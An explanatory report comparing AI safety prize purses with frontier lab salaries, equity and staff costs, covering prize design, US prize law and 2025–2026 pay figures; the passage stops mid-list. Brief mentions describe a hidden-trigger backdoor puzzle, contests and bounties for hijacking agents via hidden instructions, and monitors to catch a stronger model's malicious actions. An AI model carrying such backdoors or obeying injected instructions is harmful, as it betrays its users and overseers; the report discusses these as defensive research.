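# AI Safety Prizes Compared with Frontier Lab Salaries and Compute Budgets

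## What is an AI safety prize, and why compare it with lab pay?

An AI safety prize is a cash award for research that makes artificial intelligence less likely to cause harm. Such research includes alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model) and control (limiting the damage a model with bad aims could do). The purse, which is the total cash a competition offers across all places and rounds, can range from a few thousand dollars to tens of millions.

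People with the same skills can earn much more at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs pay some researchers millions of dollars a year. They also spend tens of billions a year on compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models. Anyone who designs a safety prize is competing with this spending and needs to know how much researcher time and compute the prize money can buy.

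### Prizes, bounties and grants

*Federal Prize Competitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) separates inducement prizes from recognition prizes. The sponsor of an inducement prize announces a reward in advance and pays whoever reaches a stated goal or places best in a contest. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a small inducement prize in AI safety. They planted a hidden trigger in an AI model that anyone could download and offered $50,000 to people who could work out what it was. Oscar Delaney's *AI safety prizes* (July 2026) gives this as an example of a problem whose answer is easy to check.

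A recognition prize rewards completed work, as the Nobel prizes do. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promises at least $100,000 in recognition prizes for good research published during 2026 on corrigibility, roughly the disposition of an AI to leave its human overseers in charge and help them correct it. Nobody has to apply. The fund's manager reads the forums and preprint servers where such work appears and picks the winners. The fund is also somewhat like an inducement prize, since it announced its money partway through the year and urged people to start work, but it encourages research on a subject rather than setting a fixed goal.

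A bounty is a posted payment for each valid finding, with no single winner. Software companies have long paid bounties for security flaws. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty programme for safety problems, such as text planted by an outsider that takes over a user's AI agent. According to Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, traditional bug bounties attract roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money.

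With a grant, the funder chooses the people and the project first, then pays them to do the work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that reviewers cut more than 800 applications to 101 full proposals, 60 of which won funding. Selecting projects this way takes a lot of work and leaves out good ones. The corrigibility fund awards both grants and prizes. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* reports that in the first round, the fund's manager read over 100 applications asking for about $2.5 million and could fund eight, for a total of $132,000, though many of the rest seemed worth funding too.

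### Who pays for failure

A prize sponsor pays only after success, while a grant-maker pays before knowing whether an idea will work. Prize entrants must therefore find the money for rent, staff and compute themselves. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) explains that a funder can contract on effort or on results, and that contracting on results moves more of the risk of failure onto the people who do the work. This can strengthen the incentive, but people take part only if they expect the rewards, including reputation and any property rights, to exceed what they spend in time, money and effort.

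Suppose ten teams each spend $100,000 chasing a $500,000 prize, and one of them succeeds. The sponsor pays $500,000 for the solution and nothing for the nine failed attempts, which cost the losing teams $900,000 in total. If every team fails, the sponsor pays no prize money. In 2004 the US military research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert in under ten hours. No vehicle finished and DARPA did not pay the prize, according to the Congressional Research Service. The main US federal prize statute requires entrants to assume all risks and waive claims against the government.

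Prize organisers tend to count this as a strength. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) notes that teams competing for the Ansari X Prize, a $10 million award for a privately built crewed spacecraft, invested over $100 million. Challenge Works, which has designed and run more than 100 prizes, takes this as evidence that cash is often not the main motive, and that teams want a seal of quality that will later bring them customers and investors. Its review also covers a less favourable 1983 model by the economist B. D. Wright, in which rival teams duplicate each other's work, keep their findings secret, and together spend more than the solution is worth.

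The Ansari ratio may not apply to AI safety. A company that wins a spaceflight prize can hope to sell flights, while a researcher who wins an alignment prize has a result that anyone can read and perhaps some job offers. If these side benefits are smaller, the purse has to provide more of the incentive.

Entrants also risk succeeding but having the sponsor disagree. Clancy and colleagues note that a vague target lets a funder keep the money by claiming that the work fell short, and that innovators who foresee this will invest less. They give a universal vaccine at least 75 percent effective against two genera of coronavirus as an example of a target precise enough for a prize, whereas "improve pandemic preparedness" would suit only a grant. *Pulling on AI Safety with Money*, an essay written for a contest that Patel ran, describes how the XPRIZE foundation changed the rules of one competition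 midway and then withheld the grand prize, although several teams had met the original objective criteria.

The same essay argues that investors would solve the financing problem if prizes were worth billions of dollars. They would back promising teams in exchange for equity, as they do with start-ups, and nobody would have to live on savings. This might well work for prizes that large, but it doesn't help with small ones, because no investor will bother to buy a share in someone's chance at $50,000.

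### The case for safety prizes, and the costs

Delaney calls grants "push" funding and prizes "pull" funding, and thinks prizes suit problems where the goal is clear but it is unclear how to reach it or who is best placed to do so.

A prize is useful when a funder doesn't know who will solve a problem, which is often the case. A funder who does know should simply pay that person. Researchers know things about their own ideas and abilities that they cannot easily prove to a grant committee, and a prize lets those with good reason for confidence come forward. Success must also be easy to check. A mathematical proof is far easier to verify than to find, whereas judging whether a policy idea is good can be harder than having the idea. A famous prize confers status as well as money, so it can attract more effort than the money alone would justify, but the publicity makes prizes a poor fit for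 sensitive areas.

Some arguments for prizes apply particularly to AI. A philanthropist whose investments are growing fast does better to pay later, and Delaney suggests that this could easily more than double what the money buys. One reader of the essay replied that the gain exists only if the funder expects higher returns than the researchers do. If everybody can double their money in a year, a researcher values £1 million today as much as £2 million next year, so the funder gains nothing by waiting. The reply seems right, though few researchers hold the kind of assets that a philanthropist made rich by AI does. Delaney also expects that advanced AI could later help judge entries, which would save scarce expert time, and that independent judges would put some distance between AI company employees who fund a prize and the researchers who win it.

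Delaney is frank about the drawbacks:

- Contestants will meet the letter of badly written criteria and miss their purpose. A panel of experts can judge quality instead, but that takes up the experts' time, and entrants learn to guess what the judges like.
- A large prize can pull people away from more important work.
- Competitors have reason to hide early results, failed approaches and useful tools, so teams waste effort on steps that others have already taken. Smaller prizes for partial results, on condition that the winners share them, would help.
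- Many capable people are too poor to finance themselves, or too cautious to gamble a year's work. A sponsor can combine a prize with grants to get round this.

A footnote adds that the winner might have done the work anyway, in which case the sponsor has bought nothing new.

Prizes suit some fields better than others. Delaney thinks the best candidate is hardware for verifying how data centres use their compute, such as a device that lets a data centre run finished models but not train new ones. An engineer can specify the cost and performance that such a device needs. Control comes next. A contest might ask for a monitor that uses a weak model and a fixed compute budget to catch a stronger model's malicious actions with some minimum reliability. Interpretability has a few suitable problems, but its methods go out of fashion within a year or so. Delaney doubts that anyone could specify a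 solution to alignment itself in enough detail, and calls policy research "probably not a good fit".

This ordering matches what economists say about research funding in general. *Scientific Grant Funding*, a survey chapter for policymakers and scholars, concludes that grants are probably the most effective support for early-stage, exploratory science, which includes much of alignment research. The case for prizes is therefore strongest for AI safety work that is closer to engineering.

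### The objection from lab pay

Proposals for very large rewards are older than Delaney's essay. In 2023, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, suggested programmes "on the scale of millions or billions of dollars" for major safety breakthroughs, for instance in interpretability. The aim was to make safety progress lucrative, as capability progress (building more powerful models) already was. The proposal takes up one paragraph in a long paper about something else and gives no method for setting the size of a reward. The paper also gives a reason for doubt, observing that AI talent is concentrated in high-paying jobs at the leading labs and that smaller labs struggle to fill positions.

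In autumn 2022, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours examining the idea of an alignment prize of up to $1 billion. The researcher's middle guess was that it would attract 175,000 hours of research, at about $5,700 an hour. A $100 million prize that attracted the same number of hours would cost about $570 an hour. The inputs were guesses, as the researcher acknowledged, and the funding climate has changed since. The researcher also worried that very large salaries for alignment researchers might be better value, because a salary buys roughly full-time work while a prize may get ten hours of someone's spare time.

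That worry leads to the objection that the people and firms best able to do the work already earn far more than a prize offers. The comparison of sums has to test this separately for people and for firms, because the objection could be right about one and wrong about the other.

For an individual researcher, a prize competes with total compensation, which is salary, bonus and the yearly value of shares combined. A lab pays this whether or not the year's research works out. Anyone who leaves a lab to enter a prize full time gives up that pay, which is the opportunity cost of entering, in exchange for a chance of winning that may be quite small. The winnings may also have to be split across a team. For entering to be worthwhile on money alone, the prize must exceed the lost pay by enough to make up for the chance of losing.

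To change what a lab does, a prize has to be worth more to it than whatever its staff and chips would otherwise produce. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a lab that divides its compute between serving customers, developing stronger models and making models safer. A chip used for one task is unavailable for the others. The paper's reference case gives 45 percent to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety. These shares are assumptions, not measurements of any real company. To double its safety share, the lab would have to take 5 percent of its total compute away from paying customers or from its next model. A prize would have to make up for the lost revenue, and probably for lost ground against competitors, to make that worthwhile.

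Which comparison matters depends on the research. For a theorist who needs only a laptop, it is the comparison with individual pay. Seger and colleagues explain that researchers can often evaluate a model's behaviour from outside by sending it questions, but that interpretability work needs nearly full access to its internals, and some research questions arise only in the largest models. A prize large enough to attract many theorists may therefore do little for research that needs a frontier lab's own systems.

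Governments have bid from a stronger position in the past. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) describes investment in AI as roughly comparable in size to the Manhattan Project, which cost about $27 billion in today's dollars, and the Moon landing, which cost $318 billion. The US government paid for both of those efforts, but private industry is paying for AI and employs most of the talent.

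### What a prize can do without outbidding anyone

A prize can be worth the money even if it doesn't influence any lab employees. Delaney partly concedes the objection, suggesting that some alignment prizes could exclude work done inside frontier companies because academics, independent researchers and non-profit staff will care more about the cash. These people have a lower opportunity cost, as do students and engineers in other industries. Recruiting newcomers is the first of three effects that do not depend on beating lab pay.

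The size of a prize may matter little to its success. In a comment on the forum copy of *AI safety prizes* (2026), a user named Austin argued that people who like prizes overrate large sums of money and underrate the work of recruiting entrants, giving them fast feedback and making it easy to take part. Austin cited a book review contest on the blog *Astral Codex Ten* that had found good writers, while some essay prizes from the funder Open Philanthropy that paid much more had disappointed. This is one person's impression, though Austin has helped run such contests.

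Prizes may also signal that a problem is important. According to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, the fund's manager hopes to enlarge a tiny field partly by paying for work and partly by "broadly signaling that the work is valuable". People disagree about whether a larger prize sends a stronger signal. Chris Leong, a second commenter on Delaney's essay, thought that money can help a new prize gain prestige, whereas Rethink Priorities cited an earlier review that had found only a weak correlation between prize money and prestige.

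The third effect is on research agendas. A sponsor writing contest rules has to say which problem matters and what would count as solving it, and other researchers may adopt that definition even if they never enter. Delaney lists this among the drawbacks of prizes, as a distortion of the field. The manager of the corrigibility fund is trying to influence research agendas in this way, and complains that nearly all AI safety money goes to testing, control and interpretability.

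## How large are AI safety prizes, and how large could a government's be?

Sponsors have offered prizes of $10,000 to $20 million for AI safety work, mostly near the bottom of that range. The Centre for AI Security and Access offered a total of $10,000 through its Africa AI Safety Prize, which closed to entries in May 2026. According to AI4D's *Africa AI Safety Prize Competition*, one track was for ways of monitoring AI harms in African communities and the other was for safety tests suited to African conditions.

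In late November 2026 Cambridge Digital Minds, a group at the University of Cambridge, opened a competition for research on how AI systems treat one another. The group's *Inter-AI Morality Prize* lists awards of $20,000, $10,000 and $2,500. Entrants must connect their work to the welfare or moral status of AI systems, and the organisers encourage but don't require links to safety. Entrants can also ask for follow-on funding, which the organisers expect to range from $10,000 to $300,000 per project. A single grant could be several times the total prize money, so the contest may turn out to be mainly a way of finding people to fund.

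A few contests have offered hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, ran SafeBench to get better benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Its *$250K in Prizes* promised three awards of $50,000 and five of $20,000, with money from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. In October 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a $300,000 contest in which people try to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in web pages and similar material. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded it, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

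Martian, a company that builds interpretability tools, has announced a $1 million prize for interpretability research, focused on models that write code. It wants methods that hold across different models, help engineers with real tasks, explain more than isolated examples and work on the largest systems. Martian gives out the money as grants and prizes, and judges each paper by how much progress it could make toward these goals, not by whether it reaches a set target.

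The largest safety prize is also one of the newest. In October 2026 an organisation called SFC offered between $5 million and $20 million for inspections of frontier labs, according to *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026). SFC calls the money a prize, though it looks more like payment for a service. An independent auditor from outside government starts and runs each inspection on the public's behalf, and hires a rival frontier lab to supply more experts, compute and AI systems. The lab under inspection takes part voluntarily, to improve its safety before it releases a model and to earn trust. The inspectors look for risks such as data escaping from a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing. The investor Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million, plus up to $5 million more at a rate of one dollar for every two from other funders. The prize therefore reaches $20 million only if those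 funders give $10 million.

| Purse | Prize | Sponsor | Date | Top award or division | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Africa AI Safety Prize | Centre for AI Security and Access | Deadline May 2026 | Two tracks | Monitoring and testing tools for African settings |
| $32,500 | Inter-AI Morality Prize | Cambridge Digital Minds, with PRISM | Deadline May 2027 | $20,000 | Research on how AI systems treat one another |
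| $50,000 | Hidden-trigger puzzle | Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel | By July 2026 | – | Finding the trigger planted in a model |
| $100,000 | Two alignment contests | AI Alignment Awards | Winners in 2023 | $16,000 | Ideas on two alignment problems |
| At least $100,000 | Corrigibility prizes | Corrigibility Research Fund | 2026 | $40,000 in September, the rest in December | Good research already done |
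| $250,000 | SafeBench | Center for AI Safety, with Schmidt Sciences | Awarded April 2025 | $50,000 | Safety benchmarks |
| $300,000 | Indirect Prompt Injection Black | Gray Swan, with four AI companies | October–November 2026 | – | Attacks that hijack AI agents |
| $1 million | Interpretability prize | Martian | Deadline February 2026 | Grants and prizes | Progress in interpretability |
| $5–20 million | Supervised peer inspections | SFC, with Jaan Tallinn | Announced October 2026 | – | Inspections of frontier labs |
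| $29.5 million | AI Cyber Challenge | DARPA | 2023–2025 | $4 million | Software that finds and repairs security flaws |

DARPA's contest was about computer security and is in the table for scale. Excluding DARPA's and SFC's, the eight prize pools total about $1.8 million, and Martian's is more than half of that. SFC's minimum is nearly three times the eight combined.

An individual's winnings are much smaller than the total purse. A SafeBench first prize was a fifth of the total, DARPA's top award was about a seventh, and teams have to share what they win. The Center for AI Safety lists 27 authors for Cybench, a SafeBench winner that tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. An equal split of its $50,000 prize would give each of them about $1,850. Igor Ivanov, who entered alone with a test of how well models understand laboratory protocols, won a second prize of $20,000.

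### Announced and paid sums

SafeBench paid its full $250,000 prize pool to eight winners chosen from nearly 100 submissions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

AI Alignment Awards advertised "$100k research contests" on corrigibility and on goal misgeneralisation (a model learning a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its developers intended). The contests drew 118 entries. It later announced seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, one of them $11,000, and five honourable mentions of $1,000. If the largest main prize was exactly $16,000 and the smallest exactly $5,000, the twelve payments totalled between $57,000 and $101,000, so the organisers may have paid anywhere from a little over half of the advertised sum to all of it.

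The worst outcome for entrants is that the sponsor shuts down. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis shifted its probability estimates about advanced AI by a stated amount. For example, it put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 at 20 percent and would pay for an argument that moved this down to 10 percent or up to 45, with more for larger shifts. The fund's money came from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November, and the fund closed. To guard against this kind of risk, Delaney advises sponsors to hold prize money in a reputable vehicle that is very unlikely to go bankrupt.

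Several sponsors keep some freedom over what they pay. Cambridge Digital Minds may give more or fewer prizes than it has listed, depending on the entries. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* lists $40,000 for the end of September 2026 and at least $60,000 for mid-December, with no fixed number of winners.

Large prizes may also pay out in stages. In 2023 the XPRIZE Foundation launched a $101 million competition for treatments that keep people healthy for longer, and more than 600 teams from 58 countries entered. In May 2025 the foundation gave the top 40 teams $250,000 each towards clinical trials, according to Fortune (2025). These payments totalled $10 million, about a tenth of the prize money, and went to teams that had yet to show their treatments worked. The size and timing of each payment therefore matter to potential entrants, as well as the total.

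### What US law allows

US law puts no upper limit on a federal prize. The main authority comes from the America COMPETES Act, and its text is in the U.S. Code's *Prize competitions*. The head of any federal agency may run a prize competition to stimulate innovation that could advance the agency's mission. Two sums matter:

- To award more than $1 million in a competition, officials need the approval of the head of the agency.
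- To offer more than $50 million, the agency must notify one Senate committee and one House committee in writing and then wait 30 days.

The committees get a month to object, but an agency head can go ahead even if they do. NASA has a separate prize authority in the U.S. Code with the same two thresholds.

Finding the money is harder. An agency may not announce a prize competition until Congress has appropriated the full prize money or an outside source, such as a company or a state government, has committed it in writing. The same rule applies to increasing the prize later. An agency therefore could not announce a billion-dollar alignment prize in the hope that a future Congress would fund it. A donor's written promise is enough, although the donor may later be unable to pay, as happened with FTX. Money that Congress appropriates for a prize stays available until the agency spends it, which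 is useful when nobody knows how many years a problem will take to solve.

The law allows prize competitions without a precise target. Besides prizes for solving a well-defined problem, it allows competitions that bring a broad range of ideas to public attention or teach entrants new skills. A contest for promising alignment research could qualify if the agency published its basis for choosing winners.

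Some of the other rules would cause more trouble for an AI safety prize. Individual winners must be US citizens or permanent residents, and companies must be incorporated in the United States and have their main place of business there. These rules would prevent a British academic, or an independent researcher living in California on a temporary visa, from winning a prize. The Cambridge competition, by contrast, accepts adults from any country, though it cannot pay people in countries under international sanctions.

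Judges may not work for a registered entrant or have a financial interest in one, so if a frontier lab entered, the agency could not use many of the best-qualified experts. The government needs a winner's written consent to take any interest in the intellectual property. It may negotiate a licence, which an agency would have to secure if it wanted every lab to be able to use a winning safety method. AI companies could contribute to the prize money, but the agency may not favour them in return.

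The Defense Department has its own authority to award prizes, under the U.S. Code's *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*. It can reward research and prototypes with potential military uses, and management practices that improve how it acquires technology. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering must approve any competition that awards more than $2 million in cash, or any single prize worth more than $20 million. Under this authority, the department must notify Congress within 15 days after it awards a procurement contract or other agreement worth more than $20 million, but it doesn't have to notify Congress about cash prizes.

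Congress has loosened these limits over time. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, no prize could exceed $10 million until the end of 2021, when Congress let the Under Secretary approve larger ones. In December 2025 Congress doubled the thresholds to their present levels.

The department can also award a procurement contract as the prize, which would give the winner of a safety prize a customer. This would suit hardware better than theory. Delaney suggests an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a set number of units, for devices that restrict a data centre to running finished models. This would require a military buyer that wanted the devices.

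Congress has already ordered one prize competition in a related field. In December 2023 it gave the department 270 days to set up a competition for technology that detects or watermarks AI-generated content. The provision did not specify a prize amount, and the authority to run the competition expired at the end of 2025.

### How much governments have offered

Federal agencies seldom offer prizes near the thresholds. In an earlier edition of its report, the Congressional Research Service counted more than 840 federal competitions since 2010, which offered more than $280 million in total, or roughly $330,000 each on average. Prize money offered under the COMPETES Act rose from $247,000 in fiscal year 2011 to over $30 million in 2016, but that was the total for all agencies using the authority.

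The US government has offered much larger prizes, including DARPA's $29.5 million. The 2021 infrastructure law provided $115 million in prizes for capturing carbon dioxide from the air, of which $100 million was for commercial plants. That is one of the largest sums the US government has put behind prizes in any field, and it needed its own provision in a very large spending law. Engineers can also measure the result by weighing the captured carbon, but few alignment problems have a similarly measurable output.

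In 2023 the British government announced the Manchester Prize, worth £1 million a year for ten years, for AI that benefits the public. Ten finalists in the first round received £100,000 each, and in 2025 the £1 million went to Polaron, a company whose software analyses the microscopic structure of materials. Because the prize is for useful applications of AI, it is a precedent more for the size of a safety prize than for its subject.

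In the United States, the AI Grand Challenges Act would create larger prizes for AI research. The National Science Foundation would run competitions with prizes of at least $1 million, in fields from health to national security. *Booker, Rounds, Heinrich, Lieu, and Obernolte Reintroduce Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act*, from Senator Cory Booker's office, also mentions problems with AI systems themselves, such as bias and tracing where content came from. PolicyRisk's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* lists AI safety and transparency among the subjects and says a prize could exceed $50 million.

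The bill would require the foundation to hold at least one competition on using AI against cancer, with at least $10 million in cash for each winner, according to PolicyRisk. Safety is one of many subjects the foundation could fund, but the bill does not guarantee a safety competition, so a director could spend the money on other subjects.

The bill is also not close to becoming law. FedScoop reports that a first version, introduced in 2024, failed to advance in either chamber. Sponsors from both parties introduced a new version on 9 February 2026. The House version went to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology and was still there when PolicySoup recorded its progress in *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*. AIP's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* lists nothing for the Senate version after its introduction. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027,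 so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce the bill again.

### Three reference purses

Precedent is therefore a better guide than legal limits to what a government might offer. It suggests low, middle and high figures of $1 million, $20 million and $100 million.

An agency could offer $1 million with very little political effort, because the COMPETES Act lets officials award that much without the agency head's approval. That amount is about three times the average federal purse and close to one year's Manchester Prize. It is also the smallest prize the AI Grand Challenges Act would allow.

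A $20 million purse would need a senior official's personal involvement but not advance notice to Congress. It matches the most that SFC might pay and is about two-thirds of what DARPA offered in its AI Cyber Challenge. Governments have also raised similar sums for alignment. The Alignment Project, a British-led grant programme, has over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

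A $100 million safety prize would be similar in size to the carbon-capture prizes and XPRIZE's healthspan competition, and roughly three times the total agencies offered under the COMPETES Act in 2016. Congress would probably have to appropriate the money specifically for the prize, and an agency using the Act's authority would have to give 30 days' notice. A prize this large is plausible only if AI safety becomes as high a priority as carbon capture was in 2021.

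People have suggested far larger prizes. Delaney raises the possibility of a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, but would rather reward smaller advances along the way. The grand prize would be paid when a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with a high degree of certainty that someone had solved it. A philanthropist could keep the money invested in the meantime, but a US agency would need to have the full amount, or a written commitment for it, before announcing the prize, and might then hold it for decades without a winner. Even $1 billion would be nearly nine times the carbon-capture money, too far from anything governments have done to use as the high case.

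SafeBench and DARPA gave between a seventh and a fifth of the purse to the best entry. If a government did the same, the winning team would receive about $140,000 to $200,000 from the low purse, $3 million to $4 million from the middle one and $14 million to $20 million from the high one.

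## What do frontier labs pay their researchers?

Most researchers at frontier labs earn several times what a university pays, but far less than the few whose offers made headlines in 2025. Job adverts are the best starting point for estimating their pay, because California requires most employers to state a pay range.

In March 2026, Anthropic advertised a salary of $350,000 to $500,000 a year for alignment researchers in San Francisco (*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, 2026). An older advert on its site listed $315,000 to $340,000 for much the same work, so the top of the range has risen by almost half. Anthropic has also offered £250,000 to £270,000 for a research post.

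OpenAI's ranges are similar. Its *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) lists $295,000 to $445,000, plus shares and, for some staff, a performance bonus. The range for work on overseeing models started slightly lower, and OpenAI offered more for work on the safety of models that handle images and sound.

Google DeepMind's salaries are lower. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) and *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) both list a range of $174,000 to $253,000, and the second asks for only two years of engineering experience. Senior roles pay much more. *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* offers up to $365,000 and a target bonus of 25 percent, which would bring total cash pay to between about $330,000 and $455,000.

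| Lab | Post | Posted | Yearly salary | Extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Multimodal safety researcher | – | $380,000–$500,000 | Shares |
| Anthropic | Alignment Science researcher | March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | Shares |
| OpenAI | Misalignment researcher | April 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 | Shares, some bonuses |
| OpenAI | Alignment oversight researcher | – | $250,000–$445,000 | Shares |
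| Google DeepMind | Senior staff scientist, Gemini safety | – | $262,000–$365,000 | Shares, 25% target bonus |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and alignment engineer | August 2026 | $174,000–$253,000 | Shares |
| Google DeepMind | Loss-of-control scientist | June 2026 | $174,000–$253,000 | Shares |

These adverts don't suggest that labs pay safety researchers less than their colleagues. Google DeepMind's *Frontier AI Research Scientist, DeepMind*, a general research post, offers $147,000 to $211,000, which is below all three of the lab's safety posts, though the job may be more junior. A safety researcher at a lab would therefore give up about as much pay to enter a prize as a colleague who builds products.

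### How shares turn a salary into total compensation

Salary is often the smaller part of what a lab pays a researcher. Most of the rest comes as shares, or as options to buy shares at a fixed price. Shares normally vest, which means employees come to own them in instalments, commonly over four years. Employees who leave lose any shares that have not yet vested.

Suppose a researcher earns a salary of $400,000 and receives $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. Total compensation is then $900,000 a year. If the share price triples soon after the grant, the shares vesting each year are worth $1.5 million and the total rises to $1.9 million. A researcher who leaves after one year to work on a prize forfeits $4.5 million in unvested shares, three-quarters of the grant. The opportunity cost of entering therefore depends on the current share price, and can be much higher than the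 package the researcher first accepted.

Many lab researchers are probably in this position. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI pay, cites a median tenure of 0.8 years for Anthropic's researchers. On a four-year vesting schedule, most of them would still be waiting for most of their first grant. Labs can further raise the cost of leaving with retention awards, which are extra shares or cash for people who stay until a set date.

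Employees who hold shares in a private company usually have to wait to sell them until there is a stock market listing or a tender offer, in which the company lets investors buy shares from employees at an agreed price. Some Anthropic employees have already sold part of their holdings privately, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that a listing could let more of them sell. Anthropic applied to list on Nasdaq in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and was still amending the paperwork on 17 November, the date of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

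Staff hold a risky asset until they can sell their shares or options. 宁明亮Seerning points out that the next group of investors sets an option's paper value, and that the option becomes wealth only when an outsider pays cash for it. If a larger company hires away the founders and leaves the start-up behind, ordinary employees' options may end up worthless. A cautious researcher might therefore value $1 million in prize money above $1 million in private shares, although anyone competing for a prize runs a large risk of not winning it.

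### The latest averages

Anthropic's listing documents show that it spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $106,920 per employee per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is about $1.28 million a year. Shares accounted for $1.1 billion of the quarter's bill, according to *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report based on one in Business Insider. The average employee therefore cost about $830,000 a year in shares and about $450,000 in other expenses, including salary, bonus, benefits and payroll taxes.

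This average is a rough guide to a researcher's pay. It includes taxes and benefits that employees don't receive as cash, and it covers sales and office staff, who probably earn less than researchers. It also slightly understates the cost per employee, because it divides the quarter's staff costs by the 5,300 people Anthropic employed on 30 September. The company has been growing quickly, so it had fewer employees on average during the quarter. Companies generally record a share award at its value on the day they grant it, so employees whose shares have since risen are gaining more than the recorded value.

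The third quarter was not unusual. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) puts Anthropic's staff costs at $3.152 billion for the first half of the year, an average of nearly $1.6 billion a quarter. Anthropic presumably had fewer employees then.

At that rate, Anthropic spends about $18 million a day on its staff. A $20 million safety prize, the middle of the three reference purses, would cover that for just over a day.

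OpenAI's British subsidiary has an even higher average. It employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, about £2.3 million ($3.1 million) each, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Guardian's reporting, lists £87 million in pay and £168 million in shares, and gives the previous year's average as £1.1 million.

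The London office is OpenAI's largest research centre outside the United States, but it also employs salespeople and lobbyists, and the biggest packages go to researchers. In a group of 110, a few very large share awards can raise the average well above the median. The pay line alone averages about £790,000 per person, roughly three times the salary Anthropic advertised in pounds, so it probably includes bonuses or other cash payments.

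### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, while Meta was recruiting for a new superintelligence lab, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman claimed that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. WIRED then reported pay packages of up to $300 million over four years.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few people in senior roles could get offers anywhere near that size. Lucas Beyer denied that he or the two colleagues who had just moved with him from OpenAI to Meta had received $100 million for signing. According to 宁明亮Seerning, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the figure lumped together different kinds of pay. But Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the offers were real and thought them fairly cheap compared with the value such people create.

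Everyone accepts that Meta offered a few people enormous packages that would pay out over several years. The accounts differ on how many people got such offers, and on how much of the money was a signing bonus rather than shares and performance pay that might never arrive. This matters a good deal to anyone deciding how large a prize should be, because a package of $300 million over four years is $75 million a year at most, and may be worth much less to the person considering it.

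The largest reported offer was Meta's to the researcher Andrew Tulloch, which could have reached $1.5 billion, but only with the maximum bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price. Tulloch refused it and joined some months later on terms that neither side has disclosed, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Kabir says Meta recruited Tulloch with a package of more than $1 billion, which seems to confuse the offer with the eventual deal. Tulloch waited to leave until Meta had launched its new Muse models, as Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, and told colleagues of the decision in September 2026.

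宁明亮Seerning argues that companies offer so much because of what they would lose if a rival hired the person instead. Training a frontier model can cost more than $100 million, and someone who improves the method may save tens of millions in compute. The argument is plausible, and it implies that top pay could fall quickly if the labs ran short of cash or the bottleneck moved elsewhere. It also implies that prize sponsors are at a disadvantage, because a lab recovers part of a researcher's pay through cheaper training runs, while a government that pays for a safety result does not.

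### Top pay in 2026

Reports from 2026 describe high pay reaching more people. The most detailed account of how pay varies within labs comes from China, in 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, which relies on interviews with recruiters and staff:

- A few people on each company's model team have packages above 100 million yuan a year, about $15 million.
- Each large company has perhaps 10 to 20 people above 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million.
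- Several dozen star graduates at each company get 5 million yuan or more, about $750,000.
- Ordinary researchers, the largest group of full-time staff, get 2 to 3 million yuan, about $300,000 to $450,000. A year earlier, an offer of a little over 1 million was normal.

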